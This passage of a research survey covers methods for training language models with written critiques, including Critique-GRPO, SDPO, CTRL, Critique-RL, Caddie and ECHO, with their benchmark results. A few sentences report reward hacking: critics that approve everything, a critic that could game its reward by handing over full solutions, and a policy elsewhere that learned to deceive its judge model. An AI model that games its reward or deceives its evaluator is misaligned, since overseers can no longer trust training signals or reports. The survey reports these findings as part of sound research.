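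| The same, with the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step examination | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The first row adds almost no information, so it is a useful baseline for extra attempts. Surprisingly, supplying the right answer didn't help, so seeing the final answer can't explain why the step-by-step critiques succeeded. These critiques may have contained much of the working, which would make the revision more like copying than correcting. Only about 60% of the critiques were valid, yet most questions had at least one successful revision.

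### Adding corrected answers to the group

Critique-GRPO uses such revisions for training. The policy first writes a group of answers to a question. If none is right, it receives a critique of each answer and revises it. The method adds a few revisions to the group, choosing right ones first, then subtracts the enlarged group's average reward from each reward. With eight wrong answers and one right revision, the average is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each wrong answer gets −0.11.

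The update raises the probability of the revised answer given only the original question, which trains the policy to write that answer without a critique. The policy would rarely have written it unaided, so a weighting called policy shaping emphasizes the answer's least likely tokens.

Zhang and colleagues trained two policies on 4,000 mathematics questions and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks:

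| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Dr. GRPO is the closest comparison, because it also doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Critique-GRPO beat it by 2.0 and 1.6 points even when the critique only stated that the answer was wrong. These gains come from the extra attempts and the changes to training. Step-by-step critiques added another 2.5 and 2.2 points, so their content accounts for a little over half of the total gain.

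Even that share is uncertain, because the average gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems) account for 1.8 of the 2.5 points. On MATH-500, the policy trained with step-by-step critiques scored 77.8%, slightly below Dr. GRPO's 78.4%.

Another experiment added the parts of the method one by one. Critiques with a single random revision raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and policy shaping added 3.1. Policy shaping applies only to revised answers, so its effect can't be fully separated from that of the critiques. Seven more correct answers on AMC 2023 account for 2.2 of its 3.1 points.

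Learning from critiques doesn't seem to require a stronger model's knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the main runs, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged slightly higher, at 48.0%, when the critiques came from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write them. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o.

### Training the first attempt from the second

A simpler approach would be to let the policy answer, receive a critique and answer again, rewarding both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning. This teaches the policy to use critiques but gives it little incentive to improve its first attempt, which it makes without one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tests two methods that aim to improve the first attempt directly.

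In the first method, self-distillation, the policy revises its answer after a critique and then learns to give the revised answer to the original question. The main difficulty is choosing the baseline for the advantage. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and after critiques all eight second attempts are right. Ordinary GRPO would subtract the average reward of the second attempts, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Self-distillation instead subtracts the average reward of the first attempts, so each revised answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

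The policy wrote the revised answer after seeing a critique, which also creates a statistical problem. The standard correction weights each answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio becomes extreme for long answers. If each of 500 tokens is just 1% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.01. The researchers found that training was more stable without this correction, although omitting it biases the updates.

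The second method trains the policy to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy can then learn from a full written critique every time it fails. It learns very little from rewards alone when success is rare. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs on the order of 1,000 attempts before the rewards reliably indicate how to improve. The theoretical analysis shows that predicting critiques changes the policy's internal representations in directions that rare rewards barely affect, but it doesn't prove that these changes lead to higher rewards.

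The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. All the scores below are for first attempts, without a critique:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
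| MATH-500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The first three tests are logic puzzles, and DAPO and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. Adding a critique and a second attempt to ordinary GRPO usually made little difference to the first attempt, but it made a large difference on Binary Matrix. Both new methods did better in every row, though they improved much more on two of the puzzles than in mathematics.

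Extra attempts can't explain the whole improvement. When the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both MATH-500 and Knights and Knaves.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out. The critic's prompt contains no answer key, but the critic is about 30 times the size of the policy and may be able to solve the puzzles itself. It is told to give concrete hints but not told to withhold the solution. The policy may therefore be learning the larger model's solutions, which aren't available in ordinary GRPO. A run trained directly on those solutions would help separate their effect from that of the criticism itself.

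### Re-scoring the original attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the second attempt altogether. Their method, SDPO, keeps the policy's original output and calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each token if it had seen the feedback first. The advantage of a token *y<sub>t</sub>* is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

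where *x* is the question, *f* is the feedback and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the output so far. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback on the answer is "Don't include n". With this feedback in the prompt, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of the code that includes *n*. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its advantage is −2.08, while a token whose probability doesn't change gets zero. The method also compares the probabilities of about 100 alternative tokens at each position, so it can indicate what the policy should have written there.

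SDPO was evaluated on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. A random half of the tests provided feedback during training, and the full set of tests provided the final score. Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many outputs as GRPO.

The feedback could include error messages from running the program and, if another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, that correct solution. Hübotter and colleagues tested these separately in runs of 60 steps:

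| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Program output, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, with the original attempt also in the prompt | 44.5% |

Training with error messages alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, and most of the gain appeared only when the policy was also given a correct answer. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that explaining the error is enough. The policy had generated the correct answer itself, so the gain did not come from a stronger model's knowledge.

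Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO came from the extra information rather than from assigning credit to individual tokens. When the researchers averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per output, the form GRPO uses, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less.

The method's success depends on how well the policy can use feedback. It helped larger Qwen3 models much more than smaller ones, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. The model that re-scores the output also has to change slowly. When it always matched the current policy, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. A frozen copy reached 48.8%, and two slowly changing versions reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

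These experiments test whether a policy can act on correct written feedback and keep the improvement. Because the error messages come from running the code, the experiments don't show what happens when a language-model critic is wrong.

### A critic that predicts the future in words

When an agent handles a customer's request, an early mistake may not cause a failure until many steps later. Reinforcement learning traditionally deals with this by training a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward *Q* of taking an action *a* in a situation *s*. It learns from the Bellman equation:

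$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,Q(s',a')\,]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s'* and *a'* are the next situation and action, and γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight. Updating *Q* towards the right-hand side, called a Bellman backup, requires only one observed step. Over many updates, information about the outcome passes back to earlier actions.

Natural-language reinforcement learning, developed by Feng and colleagues, replaces the numerical score with a written evaluation. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the model plays out an action several times and summarises the results in one prompt, then does the same for other actions to compare them. This becomes impractical for long tasks, and most tests have used simple tasks such as moving around a grid.

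*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the critic to predict a short summary of what will happen. One language model serves as the policy, the critic and the reviser of actions, with a different prompt for each role.

The method trains the critic on single recorded steps, each consisting of a situation, an action and what happened next. A slowly changing copy of the model predicts the rest of the task from what happened next. It then combines the observed step and the prediction into one description, giving more weight to the observed step, and adds an evaluation of the action. The critic learns to produce this text from the situation and action alone. This is the language version of the Bellman backup, and it can reuse old recordings because it needs only one real step at a time.

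During training, the critic predicts what will follow a proposed action and states whether the action is the best choice. If it isn't, the critic explains how to improve it. The model then writes a revised action, and the policy learns to imitate that revision without seeing the critique. For models that write out their reasoning, another step removes mentions of the critique from the reasoning before the policy imitates it.

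In one example, a customer wants to exchange several items, but the store's rules allow only one change to an order. When the agent is about to submit the first exchange, the critic predicts that the next one will fail, so the agent instead asks the customer to confirm that there are no other changes. A reward of 0 at the end of the conversation wouldn't identify submitting the first exchange as the mistake.

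### Results on agent tasks and mathematics

Hong and colleagues tested the method on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final database records. They also used the game Twenty Questions and 500 hard mathematics problems. The table shows success rates, averaged over three runs. "Choosing an action" uses a similar written critic, but the policy imitates the best of several sampled actions instead of a revised one:

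| Policy and method | Mathematics | Twenty Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 7B, natural-language RL | 53.4% | 25.8% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 7B, choosing an action | 56.4% | 24.2% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 7B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2% | 26.0% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 32B, PPO | 73.4% | 24.0% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 32B, GRPO | 71.8% | 25.6% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
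| 32B, natural-language RL | 71.5% | 31.8% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 32B, choosing an action | 71.2% | 31.4% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 32B, Natural Language Actor-Critic | 72.7% | 32.1% | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The clearest gain was on retail tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the success rate rose from 0.32 with GRPO to 0.42. The policies had trained on other retail tasks but no airline tasks, yet the smaller model's success rate on airline tasks also doubled. With the larger model, the lead over PPO was only 0.04 on retail tasks and 0.02 on airline tasks.

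The comparison with choosing an action is the best evidence that the critique's content matters. Both methods consider alternatives to the policy's first choice, so extra attempts alone can't easily explain the difference between 0.42 and 0.29. In Twenty Questions, the difference was small. Natural-language reinforcement learning did almost as well there as the new method, but it needed about five times as many played-out games per update.

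Learning from written critiques showed no clear advantage in mathematics. The smaller model did better with this method than with GRPO, but an adaptation of SDPO reached 57.1%, and PPO was slightly ahead for the larger model. Hong and colleagues expected this because they treat a solution as a single action, so the critic has no later step to predict and learns only to judge whether the solution is right.

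To test how well the critic predicts success, the researchers also had a separate language model convert each critique from the 32-billion-parameter version into a probability of success. They then calculated the explained variance, the share of the variation in actual outcomes that these probabilities account for. On 100 new retail conversations, training raised the critic's explained variance from 0.18 to 0.33. A conventional critic that predicts a number, trained on the same 1,280 conversations, reached 0.41. On airline tasks the gap was smaller, with 0.26 for the trained critic that writes critiques and 0.28 for the conventional one.

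The written critic is therefore somewhat worse at predicting whether the agent will succeed, but this may not matter much if it still suggests good changes. Explained variance measures only how well the critic predicts success, not whether its advice is right.

### The assumptions behind its guarantee

Hong and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best possible policy, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. They also assume that combining two descriptions in words has the same effect on the model's internal representations as adding the numbers in the Bellman equation. The proof depends heavily on this second assumption, because most of the rest follows from standard results. Hong and colleagues prompt the model to combine the descriptions, but nothing ensures that its representations add up correctly.

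The proof also requires that the true value of an action can be recovered from its critique. If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.8 but receive the same critique, no rule can recover both values from it. Finally, every revision must be at least as good as the original action according to the critic. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to ensure in practice. The proof shows why predicting the future in words could work like an ordinary value function, but it doesn't guarantee that a real model will improve. Tayal and colleagues likewise conclude that there are no formal guarantees of when methods based on verbal feedback help.

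### When the critique is wrong

The methods differ in how well they tolerate wrong critiques. Critique-GRPO and the self-distillation method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* both score the revised answer, so if a wrong critique leads to a wrong answer, that answer earns no reward and training doesn't reinforce it. This may be why critiques can be useful even when many of them are invalid. But this protection depends on an accurate reward. In the version of Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques, the reward comes from the critic's own verdict, so a single misunderstanding could lead the critic to prompt a bad revision and then approve it.

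No program can check revisions of creative writing. On LitBench, a set of story-writing tasks, self-distillation scored 8.80 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for GRPO. A language model gave these scores, so part of the gain may come from writing in a style that the model scores highly.

SDPO and Natural Language Actor-Critic don't check whether corrections are right. In SDPO, mistaken feedback would directly lower the probability of correct tokens. Natural Language Actor-Critic trains the policy to imitate every revised action, and the eventual reward affects this training only through what the critic has learned. Training a policy to predict critiques has a related weakness, because the policy would learn to reproduce the critic's mistakes as well as its insights.

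Tayal and colleagues warn that training on critiques can teach a model to follow them even when they are wrong. The second requirement, that the policy act on the critique, therefore partly conflicts with the first. For example, if a critic wrongly objects that a correct dose for a child is too low, a policy that has learned to take advice raises the dose. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* suggests that noisy or subjective feedback will probably need filtering, which requires some other way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

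## Training the critic itself

Training a critic to write better critiques, like filtering out bad ones, requires a way to tell good critiques from bad. Early researchers asked people to write or rate critiques. Most newer methods reward a critique if the revised answer is correct or better than the original. Critics trained this way can develop faults, such as approving nearly everything.

### Seeing a flaw and explaining it

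In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had the models' critiques.

The same model also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw, so the researchers could compare how well it detected flaws with how well it explained them. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of the critiques catching up with the yes-or-no judgments as models grew. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. So a model that gives useful scores may still be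 unable to tell a policy what to fix.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT using ratings instead of imitation. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings. The inserted bug gave raters something definite to check for. Raters agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained on those ratings were worse.

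Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. The models also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs, but they were also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off when using the critic, not when training it. They searched over 28 samples for each program and chose the critique with the highest value of

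$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

The total score for a critique adds λ for each comment to its base score. Take one critique with a base score of 2.0 and two comments, and another with a base score of 1.4 and five comments. With λ = 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, at 2.2 to 1.9, and with λ = 0.3 the long one does, at 2.9 to 2.6. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented ones. In automated training nobody removes the invented bugs, and a policy's changes to fix one may break correct code.

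### Judging a critique by its result

CTRL replaces the human ratings with a test of whether the critique leads to a working program. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a critic write several critiques of the same program, and a generator model with fixed weights revised the program once for each critique. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its unit tests and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compared the critiques with each other.

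At first, few critiques lead to a working program, so the critic would seldom earn a reward. The researchers therefore started with a supervised stage. They ran each program and gave the model hints based on the results, such as the exact error message, to help it write a critique. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without the hints.

The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The last two columns convert the published figures into shares of the programs that were wrong or right before revision:

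| Critic | Problems solved after one revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |
| Supervised stage only | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| CTRL | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer programs that already worked. GPT-4o's critiques fixed about as many programs as CTRL's but broke more than twice as many.

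With five rounds of critique and revision, CTRL reached 16.2%. The gains were smaller on other benchmarks and didn't always carry over to a stronger generator. CTRL raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision, but on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did worse with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

### Too cautious or too eager

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a critic only for the result of the revision can stop it from learning when to object. It tested three such rewards on grade-school mathematics. One gave 1 for a right revised answer, and another subtracted the original answer's score from the revised answer's score. These two are almost equivalent because the critic can't change the original answer. Both produced cautious critics whose feedback seldom made a right answer wrong but also corrected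 few wrong ones.

The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic trained with it corrected more wrong answers but still turned right ones wrong. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the generator gets 66 of 100 answers right. When the critic objects, the generator corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones. The total rewards are then:

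| Critic's behaviour | 1 for any right revision | 1 for a correction, 0.2 for staying right |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 66.0 | 13.2 |
| Objects to everything | 63.0 | 20.8 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 76.2 | 23.4 |

The critic scores highest under both rewards by objecting only to wrong answers, but it must first be able to tell which answers are wrong. Until it can, it scores highest by approving everything under the first reward and objecting to everything under the second.

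Critique-RL therefore rewards the critic's verdict directly. In the first stage, the critic receives a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. The second stage keeps this reward, adds another for a correct revision, and penalises the critic for moving too far from its first-stage behaviour.

These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B as both critic and generator:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
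|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Supervised training only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

Critique-RL scores an average of 9.0 points higher than using no critic and 3.9 points higher than CTRL. The comparison with CTRL is fairer because the generator gets a second attempt with either method.

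Rewarding verdicts at some point seems to matter more than the order of the stages. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH and CTRL scored 46.1%. Skipping the first stage gave 47.6%, and removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second gave 47.3%. In the original CTRL experiments, too, reinforcement learning hardly improved verdicts. Their score, out of 100, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the supervised stage and then to 69.1 with reinforcement learning.

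The benefit shrinks when the generator is much stronger than the critic. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained with Critique-RL raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%.

### Advice in the middle of a task

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caddie, a method that trains a critic to advise an agent before it finishes a task. During training, the agent pauses at a random step and the critic writes 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that step once with each piece. A piece of advice earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task, and training updates only the critic.

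Caddie doesn't need example critiques or separate training on verdicts. The reward for results works well without them, possibly because an unfinished task has no right answer that the critic could make wrong.

The critic and the agent both started as Qwen3-4B. In MuSiQue, the agent has to combine facts from several passages to answer a question. It searches either 20 supplied passages or all of Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text:

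| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, a much stronger model | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The small critic also helped agents it hadn't trained with. With supplied passages, Kimi K3 succeeded 38.6% of the time alone, 51.0% with Caddie's advice, and 30.2% with advice from an untrained copy of itself. Transfer to other tasks was less reliable. Caddie raised a 27-billion-parameter agent's success on customer-service tasks from 50.3% to about 58%. On a web-search benchmark, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the same agent's success from 48.8% to 44.5%.

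The timing of the advice also made a large difference. In a run with Qwen3-4B as the agent, the success rate was 17.8% with advice at step 3 and 30.9% with advice at step 4. In the main tests, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

Rewarding the critic for the agent's results can also teach it to solve the task instead of giving advice. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on a self-contained mathematics problem, the critic's best strategy may be to write the full solution for the agent to copy. They limit the method to tasks that require further searches or actions, and they instruct the critic not to answer the question itself.

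CTRL and Critique-RL use self-contained problems. A unit test can't distinguish a critique that explains a bug from one that contains the corrected program. Some evidence suggests that copying solutions from the critique doesn't explain the whole effect. When Xi and colleagues trained the generator by reinforcement learning, it reached 49.8% on MATH, or 52.4% with a majority vote of three answers. With a trained critic, the untrained generator reached 58.4%. If the critic had mainly learned to solve the problems, training the generator directly should have worked about as well.

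### Does skill at judging carry over?

All these rewards depend on an answer key, unit tests or a program that checks whether the task succeeded. A critic for essays would be easier to train if skill learned on labelled questions carried over to unlabelled ones.

The *CompassJudger-2* family of judges (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) was trained on labelled comparisons, unlike the judges in earlier sections that learned to reproduce a gold judge's scores. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B analyse the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and then choose one. They kept only the analyses that led to the labelled choice and trained smaller models to imitate them. They also added a term to the training objective, which they derive from reinforcement learning, to raise the probability of the right verdict relative to the alternatives.

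The table compares the judges with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to a factual or technical question, while JudgerBenchV2 uses real requests from users:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 23.2 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| RewardBench | 79.7 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
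| JudgerBenchV2 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

The small judge improved by 40 points on questions that have a correct answer and by 3 points on users' requests. The large judge got slightly worse on users' requests. The 40-point gain may overstate the improvement in judgment, because the small judge started well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Part of the gain may come from more consistent or usable verdicts.

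JudgerBenchV2's labels are the majority choice of three language models, so they also can't establish which judge is right about an open-ended request. Even the 3-point gain isn't clear evidence that training on questions with correct answers carries over to open-ended requests, because the training data included general preference data too. Adding the term for verdicts raised the JudgerBenchV2 score by only 0.3 points.

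A critic's verdicts can fail to transfer even between subjects that have answer keys. Xi and colleagues tested their mathematics critic, trained with Critique-RL, on TheoremQA, which also covers physics, engineering and finance. The generator was right 21.6% of the time, so a critic that marked every answer wrong would have been correct 78% of the time. The Critique-RL critic was correct 51% of the time, and a critic with only supervised training 24%. On its second attempt, the generator was right 30.4% of the time with the Critique-RL critic and 29.8% with the supervised one. More accurate verdicts made almost no difference to the generator's accuracy, and the second attempt itself may account for much of the improvement.

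### Rewarding critiques without an answer key

Without an answer key, another language model can score the critic's work. Xi and colleagues did this for news summaries, using a reward model to score the summaries and to check the critic's predictions of those scores. The average score rose from 19.9 with an untrained critic to 20.8 with Critique-RL. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the higher score doesn't establish that the summaries became better for readers.

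*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa et al., 2026) compared different ways to reward a critic for creative writing. It first found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but that these critiques improved the revised text only slightly more. Larger generators improved more from the same critiques, so a critique's value depends partly on the generator that uses it.

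The TAIScore reward comes from a judge that receives the request, the original response, the critique and the revision. The judge checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed the advice and whether the response improved in that respect. These checks are meant to avoid rewarding a critique for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with each reward, using gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They then had Qwen3-8B revise the same responses, which had an average score of 72.3 on WritingBench:

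| Feedback before the revision | Score after the revision |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3 |
| Critique from untrained gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 |
| Critic rewarded for the critique alone | 74.2 |
| Critic rewarded for the revision alone | 74.4 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 75.1 |
| TAIScore critique of a different response | 72.9 |

Revising without a critique accounted for 1.0 of the 2.8 points gained with TAIScore. The other 1.8 points depended on the critique matching the response, since a critique of something else helped less than no critique.

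The differences between rewards shrank when the researchers used the revisions to train Qwen3-8B to write better first drafts. The drafts scored 76.0 with TAIScore, 75.6 with the reward for revisions alone and 75.4 with the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, though, people preferred the TAIScore policy to the one trained with the untrained critic by 35 to 7, with 7 ties, and to the original model by 42 to 3. This comparison is better evidence than most open-ended experiments provide, although it comes from only three student annotators.

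### When the policy outgrows its critic

A critic learns to address the mistakes the policy makes during the critic's training. As the policy improves, those mistakes become less common, and the critic's advice may no longer be useful.

Polezhaev and colleagues measured this loss with Caddie. They trained the Qwen3-4B agent itself until it stopped improving, then paired it with critics trained before and after that change. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, the results were:

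| Agent | No critic | Critic trained with the original agent | Critic trained with the improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6% | 46.9% | – |
| Improved | 49.7% | 51.7% | 63.6% |

The old critic's benefit fell from 25.3 points to 2.0, while a new critic added 13.9 points. On Wikipedia searches, the old critic still added 4.8 points and the new one added 3.7, although the new critic had trained only with supplied passages.

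Kim and colleagues found a milder effect when the critic and policy didn't match. Critics trained with smaller models still raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 2.3 and 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 points for a critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself. How quickly a critic becomes outdated probably depends on the task and on how much the policy changes.

### Training the policy and critic together

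The obvious remedy is to keep training the critic as the policy learns. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, did this for agents with a method called ECHO. The policy attempts a task and receives a score from outside, and the critic writes eight critiques of the attempt. The policy tries again with each critique. GRPO then updates the policy using the new scores, and updates the critic using

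$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}$$

where *s<sub>o</sub>* is the original score and *s<sub>r</sub>* is the score after the critique. The formula is meant to give more credit for improvements near the maximum score. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05.

GRPO removes much of this difference because it is unaffected by shifting or rescaling a whole group's rewards, and all eight critiques share the same original score. The formula can still favour critiques that lead to nearly perfect retries over those that lead to moderately good ones, but has no effect on tasks that only succeed or fail. Replacing it with the plain difference in scores lowered results by 3.3 and 4.3 points on the two benchmarks with graded scores.

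The main results with Qwen3-4B were:

| Benchmark | GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (web research) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |

Training both models together improved the average by 7.3 points over GRPO, and by 4.9 points with Qwen2.5-7B. It took 11% to 25% more time. Training with the frozen critic did slightly worse on average than training with no critic.

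Li and colleagues attribute the frozen critic's poor results to staleness. But they don't mention training this critic beforehand, so it may never have been good at the task. The training curves on WebShop support their explanation better, because the run with the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later. The Caddie experiment is a cleaner test, since its old critic had clearly worked with the original agent.

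The critiques did help. Late in training on WebShop, a second attempt with a critique improved the reward by 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 points without one. The critiques also became more specific. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 13% of critiques from early in training as identifying a precise error, and 42% of those from late in training.

### The outside score remains

Joint training can keep a critic up to date, but it doesn't define a good result for either model. In ECHO, an outside score determines the rewards for both the policy and the critic. The critic also receives this score before it writes, with an instruction to treat it as "absolutely correct and final", and returns no advice when the score is perfect. It therefore doesn't have to judge whether the original answer needs changing, which is the hardest part of Critique-RL's task.

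This works on the four benchmarks because their official evaluators check definite results, such as whether the agent bought a suitable product. If the evaluator's score were wrong, the critic would learn to explain and reinforce the error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the critic might then adapt to the evaluator's quirks, and that the policy could inherit the same problem.

Kim and colleagues tried joint training on open-ended tasks, where gpt-oss-120b's judgments replaced such a check. They alternated between training the critic and the policy for three rounds. The policy's WritingBench score rose to 76.7, compared with 76.0 when they trained each model once on the same total number of examples. People preferred the jointly trained policy by 36 to 5, with 8 ties.

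The gain may come from the policy's training data rather than from the updated critic. In joint training, the policy also learned from revisions of its own newer responses in each round, while the comparison policy learned only from revisions of the original model's responses. Training the policy for three rounds with an unchanged critic would separate the two effects.

The choice of judge is also a concern, because Liu and colleagues' policy learned to deceive the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The human preferences make such deception unlikely here, but this policy also had much less opportunity to learn it, since it was trained for three rounds on fixed pairs of responses.

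## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of the experiments so far used policies with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Developers train much larger models for real use, and some have described what went wrong with their rewards.

### A judge for simulated computers

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives one of the most detailed accounts. The policy was a language model that simulates computer systems so that developers can train agents inside the simulation. Given an agent's action, such as a command typed into a terminal, it predicts what the real system would return. The team had recordings of the real responses, but requiring an exact match would have rejected many good predictions, because details such as timestamps are unpredictable, so the team used a language model to judge the predictions.

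The team compared several rewards. For one of them, the judge saw the real response and chose whether the policy's prediction or one from the policy's starting checkpoint was closer to it. Training converged slowly. The reward was always 0 or 1, and the judge's preference became unstable when both predictions were plausible but looked different.

Another version rewarded predictions that the judge rated as plausible output from a real system. Training barely converged, mainly because of false negatives. When a prediction was almost identical to the real response, the judge had no sound basis for deciding which was real. If it chose at random, a perfect prediction would get no reward half the time.

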